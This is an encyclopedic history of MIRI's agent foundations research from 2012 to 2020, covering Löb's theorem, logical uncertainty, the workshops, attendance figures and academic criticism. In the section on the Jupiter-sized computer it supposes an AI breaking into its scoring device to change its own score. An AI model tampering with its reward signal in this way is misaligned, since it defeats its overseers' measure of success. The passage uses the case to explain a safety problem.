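# How academic logicians and mathematicians engaged with and criticised agent foundations research, 2012 to 2020

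## The logic behind the research

Agent foundations is a branch of artificial intelligence (AI) research that studies idealised mathematical models of reasoning and choice. Its proponents hope that such models will help people build reliable advanced AI systems. The work draws on mathematical logic, probability theory and game theory, and consists of definitions and theorems, many of them about reasoners with far more time and memory than any real computer has. From 2012 to 2020 it was done mainly at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. MIRI was not part of a university, but it invited academic logicians and mathematicians to its workshops, and in 2016 a large funder asked academics to review its papers. The people who looked closely at the work disagreed about how good the mathematics was and how relevant it was to the AI systems that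 companies were likely to build.

### From advocacy to mathematics

MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to Open Philanthropy, the funder that later commissioned the reviews, it spent several years mostly trying to make AI safety better known. It wrote for the public, sought to influence intellectuals and co-hosted an annual conference, the Singularity Summit. According to MIRI's *2013 in Review*, in mid-2012 it entered talks to sell the Summit to Singularity University, a separate organisation, and provisionally decided to cut back its outreach. The sale closed that December. The institute also agreed to change its name to avoid confusion with the buyer, and MIRI (2013) announced the new name on 30 January. Researchers it had consulted preferred a neutral name, because they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded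 "partisan".

In April, MIRI (2013) explained why it now prioritised mathematics. Institutes at Oxford and Cambridge had taken up outreach and had more prestige than MIRI. Research on strategy (how AI will develop, and what to do about it) needed rare skills and rested on assumptions that many scholars did not share. The philosophical problems, such as what human values would amount to on reflection, were still too poorly understood to state precisely. By contrast, any mathematician with the right background could quickly grasp a well-posed mathematical problem and enjoy working on it, "whether or not they think it's a socially important problem". MIRI hoped that the philosophical problems would eventually be given a mathematical form too, as Claude Shannon had given one to the concept of information.

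As evidence that this could work, MIRI reported that the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers had commented on a draft of its first result within hours of the draft appearing online. One comment was weak support for a strategy. MIRI had also chosen its problems partly because they could interest people who did not share its worries about AI, so a mathematician's later interest in one of them was no sign that the mathematician thought it mattered for AI.

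### Three questions for mathematicians

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, by the MIRI researchers Soares and Fallenstein (2014), was the fullest early statement of the programme. Their agenda covered how to make an AI system accept correction and how to give it good goals, along with three questions in logic and neighbouring fields.

One problem was how a reasoner can trust itself. Suppose an AI system rewrites its own program or designs a more intelligent successor. It cannot check in advance what the successor will do in every situation, because if it could foresee every move, the successor would not be more intelligent. It has to rely on a general argument, roughly that the successor reasons the same way it does and that this way of reasoning is sound. Theorems from the 1930s and 1950s make that argument hard to state and prove.

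Another question was how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a box containing a Rube Goldberg machine, an overcomplicated chain of levers and chutes. A ball goes in at the top and comes out of one of two exits. Ordinary probability theory deals with a person who does not know which machine is in the box. It does not cover someone who knows exactly how the machine is built but still cannot work out where the ball will come out. That person is uncertain only about what follows logically from what they know, which is called logical uncertainty.

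The remaining question was how programs should act when they can read each other's code. The standard test is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players either cooperates or defects. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. When a program plays against an exact copy of itself, the two must make the same move, so mutual cooperation looks like the sensible result. But if the program reasons that its move cannot physically affect its opponent's, and so treats the opponent's move as fixed, it will defect, and so will its copy.

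### How arithmetic can describe proofs

All three questions involve a formal system in which sentences can describe proofs. The usual choice is Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the natural numbers. They cover zero, the step from each number to the next, addition, multiplication and induction. Induction is the principle that if zero has some property, and the property holds for the next number whenever it holds for a given number, then every number has it. "PA proves A" means that there is a derivation of the sentence A from these axioms. A computer can check whether a given text is such a derivation.

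PA is about numbers and not about sentences, but Kurt Gödel found a way round this in 1931. Give every symbol of the language a number, and a whole formula can become a single number as well. If its symbols have the numbers 3, 1 and 4, for instance, then 2³ × 3¹ × 5⁴ = 15,000 records them in order, and anyone can recover them by factorising. Proofs are sequences of formulas, so they too receive code numbers. "This text is a proof of that sentence" then becomes a relation between two numbers, which PA can express. The provability predicate, written □A, is the arithmetical formula for "some number codes a proof of A in PA". Martin Löb isolated three facts about it in 1955:

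1. If PA proves A, then PA proves □A.
2. PA proves that if □(A → B) and □A, then □B.
3. PA proves that if □A, then □□A.

The proofs that follow also need the diagonal lemma, which states that for any property of sentences that arithmetic can express, there is a sentence D such that PA proves "D is true if and only if D has the property". Logicians loosely call D self-referential. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* cautions that the two sides of this equivalence provably have the same truth value but need not have the same meaning. Sameness of truth value is enough for every proof that follows.

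### The theorems of Gödel, Tarski and Löb

Applying the lemma to the property of having no proof in PA gives Gödel's sentence G, for which PA proves that G holds exactly when □G fails. If PA proved G, it would also prove □G, by fact 1, and hence the negation of G, which would make PA inconsistent. So if PA is consistent, it does not prove G. PA can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves "if PA is consistent, then G". If it also proved its own consistency, it would prove G, which a consistent PA cannot do. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that a consistent system containing enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency.

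The theorem shows that PA, like any such system, cannot prove its own consistency. This is no reason to doubt that PA is consistent, and a proof is possible outside PA. Gerhard Gentzen gave one in 1936, using a form of induction that extends beyond the natural numbers and that PA cannot justify.

Alfred Tarski's theorem prevents a reasoner from making the stronger, simpler claim that everything it proves is true. To state this in one sentence of arithmetic, the reasoner needs a formula True(x) for which PA proves "True(A) if and only if A" for every sentence A. If such a formula existed, the diagonal lemma would supply a sentence L that PA proves equivalent to "L is not true". With L in place of A, PA would prove that L is true exactly when it is not. A consistent system therefore has no such formula, although arithmetic can define its own provability.

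The remaining option is to express soundness one sentence at a time, by asserting □A → A ("if PA proves A, then A") for each A. Logicians call these assertions reflection principles. Anyone who trusts PA accepts all of them, but Löb's theorem shows that PA proves □A → A only when it already proves A. Löb was answering a question Leon Henkin had posed in 1952 about sentences equivalent to their own provability, and he showed that PA proves all such sentences.

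The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* gives a short proof that needs only the three facts and the lemma. Assume that PA proves □A → A.

1. By the diagonal lemma there is a sentence B such that PA proves B ↔ (□B → A).
2. From left to right this is B → (□B → A). By facts 1 and 2, PA proves □B → (□□B → □A).
3. By fact 3, PA proves □B → □□B. Together with step 2 this yields □B → □A.
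4. The assumption was □A → A, so PA proves □B → A.
5. But □B → A is exactly what B is equivalent to, so PA proves B.
6. By fact 1, PA proves □B, and by step 4 it proves A.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case of Löb's theorem. If A is a falsehood such as 0 = 1, then □A → A is equivalent to "PA does not prove 0 = 1", which means that PA is consistent. By Löb's theorem, PA can prove this only if it also proves 0 = 1.

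*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) illustrates the oddity with the Riemann hypothesis, which was open at the time. A mathematician with no idea whether the hypothesis is true would still like to say that if PA proves it, then it is true. But if PA could prove that conditional, it would prove the hypothesis itself. A reasoner that works in PA can therefore trust its own proofs in this way only for sentences it can prove anyway, where the trust is useless. MIRI called the resulting difficulty for self-improving systems the Löbian obstacle.

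*Open technical problem* compares Löb's theorem to a self-fulfilling prophecy. *Löb's Theorem for implicit reasoning in natural language* uses the example of party invitations, because the phrase "you are hereby invited" refers to itself. If a group of friends will all come to a party provided they can show by argument that it will happen, and they all know this about one another, common sense allows two outcomes. Either they all expect the party and it happens, or they all expect no party and nobody comes. If the friends reasoned by the rules of PA, only the first outcome would be possible. They could prove "if we can prove that the party will happen, it will happen", so by Löb's theorem they could prove that it will happen, and they would come.

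Programs that look for proofs about each other are in much the same position as the friends, and here the theorem helps, because it can lead two copies of a suitable program to cooperate. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) still uses it this way. The theorem is also not specific to arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) points out that if one reads □ as "the agent knows", the theorem still follows wherever knowledge obeys the corresponding conditions. A designer who replaces PA with some other account of belief may therefore meet the same obstacle.

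### Why coherent probabilities make a reasoner omniscient

Using probabilities is a natural way to avoid certainty and its paradoxes, and logicians had a standard account of probabilities over sentences by the 1960s. The account starts from complete theories. A complete theory is a consistent set of sentences that contains, for each sentence A of the language, either A or its negation. It can be thought of as a full description of a way things might be. A coherent probability assignment spreads a total weight of 1 over the complete theories, and the probability of a sentence is the combined weight of the theories that contain it.

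Under this definition, as one would want, the probabilities of a sentence and its negation sum to 1, and if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. But suppose a reasoner is certain of the axioms of PA, so that all the weight lies on complete theories that contain them. A complete theory contains everything that follows from its members, however long the derivation, so every theorem of PA has probability 1. Philosophers call this problem logical omniscience.

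PA either proves or refutes the statement that the digit of π in decimal place 10¹⁰⁰ is a 7, by a calculation that no computer could finish. A coherent reasoner must therefore give the statement a probability of 0 or 1, although a sensible person would say one in ten.

A coherent reasoner that is certain of the axioms of Peano arithmetic (PA) can be uncertain only about sentences that PA neither proves nor disproves. One of these is the sentence that codes "PA is consistent". The reasoner can assign it a probability below 1 because some complete theories contain all the axioms of PA along with the negation of that sentence.

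No program can compute coherent probabilities for all sentences while giving the axioms of PA probability 1. If one could, its probabilities could be used to compute a complete, consistent extension of PA, which Gödel's first incompleteness theorem rules out. Soares and Fallenstein accepted this and asked for an approximation, in which a limited reasoner might consider any assignment of truth values that looks consistent so far and discard it once a contradiction is found. MIRI went on to spend much of its effort on how to do this well, and its best-known result, logical induction, was an answer.

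### The people and the dates

The proponents were mostly MIRI's own researchers. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the institute, and Soares became its executive director. Fallenstein, Scott Garrabrant, Abram Demski, Andrew Critch and Patrick LaVictoire wrote or co-wrote much of the mathematics. The visitors came from universities and companies and stayed from a weekend to three weeks. The rosters in MIRI's *Research Workshops* include mathematicians John Baez and Will Sawin, and philosophers Kenny Easwaran and Catrin Campbell-Moore.

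The academic reviewers of 2016 were seven computer science professors and one graduate student, whose names Open Philanthropy withheld. Their verdict therefore doesn't represent the view of mathematical logicians as a profession. Open Philanthropy also consulted four of its technical advisers, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Some of the people who evaluated the research had also been involved in it. Christiano was the lead author of MIRI's first mathematical paper, and Daniel Dewey, who spent about 100 hours studying the agenda for Open Philanthropy, had been a guest at the second workshop.

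The main dates are these:

- November 2012: MIRI holds its first workshop on logic, probability and reflection, with four participants.
- January to April 2013: the institute takes its present name and makes mathematics its priority.
- December 2014: the research agenda appears, with six supporting papers that MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) lists. It receives the title "Agent Foundations" only in July 2016.
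- July 2016: MIRI's *New paper* (2016) announces a second agenda, on machine learning, which is to take about half of the researchers' time.
- Later in 2016: Open Philanthropy grants MIRI $500,000 despite "strong reservations" about the research, and MIRI publishes logical induction.
- 2017: MIRI shifts its main effort to new work that MIRI later described as "engineering-heavy", most of it unpublished. Agent foundations continues alongside.
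- December 2020: in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares writes that the project he had been most excited about among those begun in 2017 has "largely failed".

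## The workshops and the mathematicians who came

From late 2012 MIRI did much of its mathematics at small workshops. Around ten people met for between a weekend and three weeks, worked on one group of related problems and wrote up rough results afterwards. In Open Philanthropy's *10-27-2013 conversation about MIRI strategy*, Yudkowsky said the strategy was to bring together people who could map the theoretical problems, and the tactic was to hold research workshops.

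Paul Christiano, then at UC Berkeley, came to the experimental workshop of November 2012 with an idea for a system that assigns probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. He worked on it with Yudkowsky and two Google employees, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. They spent a week proving that one version after another could not work, and the day after the workshop was due to end, they found one that seemed to work.

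That persuaded MIRI to hold five more workshops in 2013. According to MIRI's review of that year, the workshops were meant to find people to hire, introduce researchers to the problems, and make progress on them. Each began with a day or two of tutorials. Anyone with a strong mathematical background could apply, and MIRI received 227 serious applications between June and December. By the end of the year it had judged 60 of the applicants promising, and 23 of those had already attended. About half of the 23 had had little or no contact with MIRI before applying.

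### The 2013 series

The April workshop lasted three weeks and had twelve participants. MIRI wanted to try as many problems as possible, to learn which were tractable and who was good at them. It had planned for the eight newcomers to leave after nine days, and only five people stayed for all three weeks. The group made most progress on Christiano's probabilities, on programs that cooperate by finding proofs about each other, and on the Löbian obstacle. Later workshops lasted a week and had narrower subjects.

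In July, eight people worked on self-trust and on probabilities for mathematical statements. MIRI thought they got less done per day than the April group. Their main result was a theorem by Will Sawin, a mathematician then at Princeton. He proved that a reasoner who uses one attractive method of learning general laws of arithmetic from examples will become certain of some falsehoods.

The September workshop was about decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. Its eleven participants included Kenny Easwaran, a philosopher at the University of Southern California, and Cameron Freer, a logician at MIT. In November the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford hosted a workshop with another eleven participants. They included Gregory Wheeler and Catrin Campbell-Moore from the philosophy department in Munich, Ramana Kumar, who worked on computer-checked proofs at Cambridge, and Jan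 Leike, a computer scientist from Freiburg.

In all, 35 people took part in the 2013 workshops. Another seven came only for an opening day, including the philosopher and logician Hannes Leitgeb and the mathematician Nik Weaver. Fifteen of the 35 had doctorates, nine of them in mathematics, but only three held a university post at assistant professor level or above. Nearly all were under 30 and had published little. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, concluded that the workshops needed more experienced people, who would know the related results and how to write for peer review.

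### The December 2013 workshop

Thirteen people attended the last workshop of the year, in Berkeley from 14 to 20 December. MIRI had announced that it would cover the Löbian obstacle, probabilistic logic, and the overlap between logic and probability. Nate Ackerman, a logician, and Jeremy Hahn came from Harvard, and Sawin, Freer and Wheeler returned.

The best-known visitor was John Baez, a professor of mathematics at UC Riverside who had worked on category theory and quantum gravity. He already knew of MIRI's concerns because he had interviewed Yudkowsky for his online column. A commenter on *John Baez Interviews with Eliezer (Parts 2 and 3)* recalled that Yudkowsky had argued in the interview that Baez should not spend his time on environmental problems, and that Baez had replied "Ably argued!" and apparently carried on as before.

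During the workshop Baez posted about Löb's theorem on Google+. Timothy Gowers, a prominent mathematician who had commented on MIRI's first paper that spring, asked for at least a hint of what the theorem had to do with AI. Qiaochu Yuan, a Berkeley mathematician who had been at two of the earlier workshops, answered with a toy version of the Löbian obstacle. In it, an AI system can trust its successor's conclusions only where it could already have proved them itself, so it is unclear why it should build the successor at all. Another reader disputed this explanation, though not the theorem, objecting that being able to prove something is different from knowing that it is worth proving.

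Baez then wrote about the workshop on his blog, Azimuth. According to the blog post *Logic, Probability, Reflection, and more* (2014), he reported two main themes, scientific induction in mathematics and Löb's theorem. The participants recommended his account as an introduction to their own reports.

Results from earlier workshops had taken a long time to appear, even as drafts, so this time the participants experimented with setting aside part of the week, and the days just after it, for writing. They produced seven short papers.

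Hahn's paper was about induction. A mathematician who keeps finding larger twin primes (pairs of primes that differ by two) should become slightly more confident that there are infinitely many. The best existing proposal for assigning probabilities to mathematical sentences came from Abram Demski, then at the University of Southern California. His method builds a complete theory by drawing sentences at random, short ones more often, and discarding any that contradict those already kept. The probability of a sentence is its chance of ending up in the theory.

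The group found a case that this proposal seems to get wrong. Suppose a reasoner learns that exactly 90% of the numbers up to 10¹⁰⁰ have some property Q, and knows nothing else about Q. It should give probability 0.9 to the claim that an arbitrary number n in that range has Q. But if n has a short definition, "n has Q" and its negation are both likely to come up early, and equally likely to come up first. Either one fits the evidence, so the proposal assigns a probability near 0.5.

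Four papers dealt with the other theme:

- Yudkowsky described a flaw in one way round the Löbian obstacle, in which each agent in an endless line trusts the proofs of the next. Every agent can prove that a later one will press a certain button, so none of them ever presses it.
- Benya Fallenstein, then at Bristol, showed that a weaker kind of trust avoids this problem.
- Nate Soares, then at Google, combined the weaker trust with an older method. He called the result "Fallenstein's monster" because it looked stitched together.
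- Nisan Stiennon of Stanford wrote up an answer to a question about definitions. In these constructions each theory has an axiom that mentions the next theory, and so on without end, so it is not obvious that the description picks out one particular sequence of theories. Fallenstein had guessed that in general it would not. Sawin guessed that it would, and was right.

Fallenstein also wrote the remaining two papers. One showed that a formal system in an earlier MIRI paper only narrowly avoided a known problem, and the other disproved a conjecture.

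The group's work was rough because they wrote it quickly. Hahn said that none of their ideas for replacing Demski's proposal was polished enough to count as a complete one, though they were happy with their progress. When a reader thought he had found a mistake in the paper, Hahn said there might be one, since he had been rushed, and offered a clearer example. Demski was not convinced that the example was a problem. He thought the evidence would favour simple rules, such as "Q holds for every number not divisible by 10", and that these would raise the probability. The format let them have this argument in public within days, while everyone still remembered the details.

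Visitors seem to have enjoyed the workshops. MIRI, the host, asked first-time participants in 2013 how happy they were to have come, on a scale from 0 to 10, and the median answer was 8.5. The question did not cover whether they thought the work would help with AI.

### Good mathematics, whatever its use

A visitor could think the problems worth a week's work without having any view about AI. Stiennon's paper, for example, could interest a logician even if nobody ever built a self-modifying machine. It is about whether two lists of theories must be equivalent if both fit the same description, in which every theory extends Peano arithmetic and is defined in terms of the next. Peano arithmetic proves that they must, and this turns out to be another way of stating Löb's theorem.

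Muehlhauser wrote that he had found earlier academic work related to every problem Yudkowsky had described. He traced research on cooperation between similar agents back to Anatol Rapoport in 1966, and he cited Jürgen Schmidhuber's papers from 2003 onwards for stable self-improvement. He thought many of the problems could be stated without mentioning AI.

Yudkowsky went further and argued that thinking about AI was a good way to find mathematics. The four people at the first workshop had kept going because they felt that a rational agent ought to be able to reason about itself somehow. Without that hope, he thought, they would have stopped at more impossibility results. An outside reader of the draft pointed out that its main theorem, as printed, was trivial. A missing prime mark in the statement had caused the error, and the proof already established the stronger result intended.

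MIRI's leaders accepted most of this strong case for the mathematics, but they doubted that the mathematics would get them what they needed. Muehlhauser wrote that people who approached a problem as they would for a mathematics journal could "work all day" on something very close to MIRI's concerns that had no discernible value to MIRI. He said the people who had contributed most were those thinking explicitly about AI. The workshops had also led to less independent work than he had hoped. The strong researchers he talked to complained most often that MIRI's work was not formal enough or took too much effort to understand.

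Jacob Steinhardt, a Stanford researcher who had attended in April, suggested that differences in culture and communication might be a bigger obstacle for MIRI than the number of steps in its argument. He said this in a January 2014 conversation that MIRI (2014) summarised. He would have introduced AI safety by discussing badly engineered software and society's growing reliance on autonomous systems.

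If the problems were interesting only as mathematics, visitors such as Baez and Sawin had no special reason to come back to them, since their own fields had plenty of good problems.

### Reading groups and newcomers

For a while after the 2013 workshops, MIRI concentrated on its own staff and past participants. MIRI's *Research Updates* (2014) reported four new research hires, and all nine people at the May 2014 workshop had attended an earlier one.

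Meanwhile, supporters elsewhere were holding their own meetings, called MIRIx and modelled on the TEDx talks. Sam Eisenstat organised one at the University of Waterloo in Canada. His invitation, *MIRIxUW workshop* (Eisenstat, 2015), proposed lunch, followed by an afternoon of mathematics at the whiteboards. Four people came in February 2015. They discussed three papers on probability and logic and spent most of their time on one by Christiano, Eisenstat told the group's mailing list in *MIRIxUW workshop report* (Eisenstat, 2015). The work drew on many fields, and Eisenstat thought first-order logic was the most important one to learn. *Notes for the next MIRIxUW workshop* recommends four chapters of a standard logic textbook, and an easier book for anyone who found them too hard.

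These study groups were for beginners, but they could lead to work with MIRI or to new mathematics. Eisenstat attended a MIRI workshop that May and had joined the institute by late 2017. The host of a Seattle group wrote *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* after the group's discussions led to the idea of looking for a probabilistic version of the theorem.

Between May and August 2015 MIRI held six three-day introductory workshops, each with nine to eleven people. Three were on decision theory, two on logical uncertainty and one on Vingean reflection, MIRI's name for the question of how an agent can trust a successor more intelligent than itself. The newcomers included the philosopher Ben Levinstein from Oxford, the theoretical computer scientist Holger Dell from Saarland and the physicist Jess Riedel from the Perimeter Institute. MIRI hoped to start joint projects with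 people from different backgrounds, and several workshops led to posts on its research forum.

The April 2016 workshop was more specialised. Eight people, half of them from universities, discussed self-reference in type theory, a foundation for mathematics that many proof-checking programs use. They wanted to study systems that can model themselves.

### From logic to machine learning

In May and June 2016 MIRI ran the Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI, which included four workshops of one or two days. They covered transparency, robustness to error, how to specify preferences, and agents that have to deal with the effects of their own actions and with other agents. MIRI counted fourteen people at the workshop on robustness and twenty at each of the others. Participants came from institutions including Oxford, Carnegie Mellon, Princeton, the Australian National University, Google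 and IBM. The workshops were about twice the usual size, and none was about mathematical logic.

Four workshops on machine learning followed between August 2016 and April 2017, as MIRI began to divide its effort between two agendas. Participants looked for long-term safety problems they could model in existing learning systems. People from Berkeley, Harvard and Montreal attended the first workshop. The last had seventeen participants, more than any other workshop for which MIRI published a roster.

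Work on logic continued, mostly among people who already knew it well. MIRI held two more workshops in the original series in August and November 2016, and described most or all of the participants as veterans. In March 2017 it held a weekend on agent foundations for people who had not worked much with it before. That November, ten researchers who had all attended earlier workshops met to compare agent foundations with Christiano's approach at OpenAI. The last workshop listed is a weekend in July 2018 for research interns from MIRI and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI.

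### Who came back

The table counts each person on MIRI's published rosters once per year. "Academic" means MIRI listed a university or research institute beside the person's name. The table omits the 2016 colloquium series because MIRI named only the institutions. One version of the rosters mistakenly repeats the November 2017 names under April 2017, so the count uses a version without that error. The April 2013 names in the version used match MIRI's announcement at the time.

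| Year | People | Returning from an earlier year | New, academic | New, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 35 | 4 | 25 | 6 |
| 2014 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 2015 | 44 | 9 | 24 | 11 |
| 2016 | 33 | 20 | 5 | 8 |
| 2017 | 34 | 15 | 8 | 11 |
| 2018 | 13 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

The figures for 2017 and 2018 probably undercount academics, because MIRI gave no affiliation for seven of the 2017 newcomers and listed its interns' affiliation as MIRI.

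Of the 66 new academic visitors, 49 came in 2013 or 2015, and 20 of those 49 came again in a later year. The workshops clearly worked as a way of recruiting, since six of the 20 joined MIRI's staff: Fallenstein, Demski, Patrick LaVictoire, Jessica Taylor, Andrew Critch and Scott Garrabrant. Soares, who had come from Google, also joined. He had taught himself much of the mathematics in 2013 from a reading list on MIRI's website.

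They were less successful at retaining people who stayed in academic logic, mathematics or philosophy. Ackerman, Hahn, Easwaran and Campbell-Moore each came to one workshop. Sawin and Wheeler came to two, both in 2013. Freer came to four, but by the last two, in 2016, he was working for companies and the workshops were about machine learning.

Some visitors collaborated without joining MIRI. Sawin wrote up his July 2013 theorem with Demski, and Kumar, Leike and Levinstein each later published a paper with MIRI researchers. Attendance is therefore an imperfect measure of interest, but it shows that few outside logicians made the problems a regular part of their work.

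The published rosters do not list Baez at another workshop. Two months after his visit, he gave MIRI an interview, *John Baez on Research Tactics*, which introduces him as working on the mathematics of networks and information theory in the hope of understanding biology and ecology.

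## The case for starting from mathematical logic

MIRI's reasons for choosing its problems did not depend on a forecast of how people would build advanced AI. Soares explained these reasons most fully in a July 2015 essay (MIRI, 2015), and defended them in September 2016 when he replied to the people who had reviewed MIRI's papers for Open Philanthropy.

In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) expected every general-purpose AI to meet problems that it could not settle by deduction in the time it had. For example, it might have to guess the output of a long computation, which might be its own program. Soares thought nobody could yet say what good reasoning looks like in that position, even for a machine with unlimited computing power. He wanted to answer that question before anyone relied on practical shortcuts.

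### The computer the size of Jupiter

Soares asked his readers to imagine a Jupiter-sized computer connected to the internet and to robotic factories. Its goal is to make as much diamond as possible, defined as carbon atoms each bonded to four others, and it may get the carbon by any means. Soares said that nobody knew what program to run, even though the goal is simple and computing power is plentiful.

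For some tasks, people did know a method that would work in principle. Suppose an indestructible box shows pictures, asks questions about them and scores the answers. A program could treat every possible program up to some length as a hypothesis about the box. It would discard those that don't match what it has seen, give more weight to the simpler ones that remain, and choose the answers they predict will score highest. AIXI, an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter described in 2000, works roughly this way. The search would take far too long on any real machine.

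It does not work for diamonds, because the program uses its hypotheses only to predict its score. A diamond-maker has to find the carbon atoms in its model of the world and check their bonds. It must still be able to do this after it learns more physics and its model changes from atoms to protons, neutrons and electrons. Giving the machine a score for diamonds doesn't solve the problem, because unless the scoring device is indestructible, the plan with the highest score is probably to break into the device and change the score.

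Soares concluded that most AI researchers were looking for practical ways to do what unlimited computing power could already do in principle. MIRI wanted to work on the problems that would remain even with that power. One was self-knowledge. AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, is assumed to stand outside the world it models, so it cannot represent the possibility of dropping an anvil on its own head.

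MIRI's favourite precedent was chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe correctly argued that the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, had a person hidden inside it. But he also argued that no machine could play chess, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the one before and a move in chess does not. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly if it had time to search every possible continuation of the game. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, could not search them all, but its designers needed the idea of a tree of moves before they could look for shortcuts through it. In his essay *Unbounded analysis*, Yudkowsky suggested that Shannon's outline would have helped Poe more than Deep Blue's code would have. Demski later called the essay the standard reference on unbounded analysis in a comment on johnswentworth's *Infinite Data/Compute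 Arguments in Alignment* (2020).

One of Open Philanthropy's advisers objected that real AI systems would rely on heuristics, or rules of thumb, and so would not run into the paradoxes of formal logic. Soares agreed that they would use heuristics, but wrote that if these approximate a method that would not work, they probably won't work very well either. He added that self-reference causes problems outside logic too. For instance, one can write a program that runs a given predictor on the program's own code and then does the opposite of what it predicts. If the program has time to run the predictor, the prediction will be wrong, whether the predictor uses proofs, statistics or another method.

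This is a good reason to think that changing the method of reasoning does not automatically remove the problem. It does not show that a working AI system will often encounter such cases, or that it will do badly if it handles them imperfectly, as people do.

The historical precedents also support less than MIRI wanted. Besides Shannon, Soares cited Alan Turing and Alonzo Church on computation and Andrey Kolmogorov on probability. He listed only successes, so we cannot tell from his examples how often such attempts work. Shannon also moved directly from perfect play to practical approximations, such as counting the pieces on each side. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledged that application had often come before theory, but argued that some of the theory had to come first when mistakes could kill people.

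One reader of *MIRI's technical research agenda* thought that safety and capability had to develop together, and that even a primitive prototype was immensely valuable for thinking about safety. Yudkowsky accepted that some mistakes are more likely to go unnoticed without a prototype, because nobody can run a program that needs unlimited computing power.

### Why logic

Another adviser thought MIRI believed that reliable reasoning would resemble logical proof, so that obstacles to proof would be obstacles in practice. Soares said this was not quite the idea. He said that practical advanced AI would almost certainly not be based on logic, and that the systems he had in mind need not resemble theorem-provers any more than people do. He used logic because it was the main mathematical tool for handling claims such as "this program outputs 7". Researchers studying uncertainty about programs could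 write such claims in a formal language and then look for a way to assign them probabilities. Soares said MIRI would be happy to switch to better tools when they appeared.

In *Unbounded analysis*, Yudkowsky described how work on successors led to the same choice. The aim was a simple model of an agent that builds another agent like itself. If the agent could simulate its successor exactly, the successor could not be more capable than the agent, so he required the agent to approve its successor without knowing exactly what it would do.

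An agent that proves general statements about its successor in first-order logic meets this requirement. The agent is very unrealistic, but nobody knew how to make it work, so the model included at least one hard part of the problem. Yudkowsky conceded that the difficulty might come from the logic and not affect an agent that reasons with probabilities. If so, he wanted someone to show how probabilities would avoid it.

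In 2013 Yudkowsky had also given proof a possible role in real systems. His post *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* announced a draft paper on the Löbian obstacle and argued that the risks of self-modification accumulate. If each change an AI makes to itself has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of ruining its goals, the chance that the goals survive 1,000 changes is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. A proof is as reliable as its axioms, so if the axioms are true, a long series of proved changes carries no extra risk at each step. Yudkowsky therefore thought that something like proof might suit certain changes at certain stages, particularly because a computer chip is a very predictable environment. This goes further than Soares's later defence, in which logic is just a convenient language for a theory.

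Jacob Steinhardt questioned this part of the case in the October 2013 conversation that MIRI (2013) transcribed. Yudkowsky doubted that testing could make anyone even 90% sure of a superintelligent system, because 10,000 trials in simulation are not run under the same conditions as the first trial in the real world. Steinhardt thought a system could be robust without a theorem-prover at its centre. He said that almost no decision in the brain comes from a single place. He also doubted that AI researchers generally saw reflection as an important problem, or that mathematicians had the best skills for the work.

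Dario Amodei asked whether every component had to meet MIRI's standard. Yudkowsky said he would be basically happy to put a well-understood learning algorithm for vision into a safe AI. He was worried about the parts that set policy and control self-modification, so his case for rigour applied mainly to those parts and not to the whole system.

### Loose threads and strange branches

The reviewers also wondered why MIRI didn't use easier ways around the Löbian obstacle, such as giving an agent enough extra axioms to trust a long but finite line of successors. Soares replied that this helped in a sense but missed the point. The best available models of abstract reasoning could not handle self-reference, and he said MIRI wanted to use that failure to find the underlying problem, not to get arithmetical agents running. He called this method tugging on loose threads and thought it was common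 across the sciences. Choosing which thread to tug took mathematical intuition, which he found very hard to pass on.

MIRI chose only problems that researchers could already make progress on, that ordinary AI research was unlikely to solve, and that would be unsafe to leave to an AI system. Soares and Fallenstein considered program verification, which means proving that software meets its specification, to be crucial, but they left it out because a large community was already working on it.

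Soares expected MIRI to make more of a difference on questions that did not fit any established part of computer science. He thought some deep problems might be badly suited to the usual methods rather than especially hard. He described MIRI's best results as "low-hanging fruit on strange branches". For example, Löb's theorem is a strange tool for game theory, but it had helped show that programs can cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma without being exploitable, even when they are not copies of each other.

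He gave this as part of the reason for having a non-profit do the work, since the problems often fit poorly in universities. It also made the work harder to judge, because a result that belongs to no field has no obvious group of specialists who know whether it is new, difficult or important.

### Would AI developers solve it anyway?

In June 2013, commenters on *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* argued about whether the research was needed. One critic said that natural selection and culture had produced people who change their own habits of thought without running into problems with Löb's theorem. The critic thought developers of advanced AI would probably also end up with systems that avoided these problems, whether or not MIRI took special care.

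A defender of the paper, who described their views as milder than Yudkowsky's, replied that one could have said the same to the first people who formalised logic. Humans already reasoned quite well without formal systems, but formalising logic had still been worthwhile. The critic thought the comparison missed the point, because theory might well be useful, but AI developers would either never need this piece of it or would work it out for themselves.

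The critic also asked for a realistic example of an AI going wrong. The defender suggested an agent that can earn ten dollars by destroying itself. To turn the offer down, the agent has to believe that its future decisions will do more good than ten dollars would, and an agent that relies on proof has trouble justifying that belief. The critic replied that only agents that rely on proof have this problem. The defender agreed that real agents probably wouldn't use logic so naively, but said nobody had shown how an agent could avoid the problem by using probabilities.

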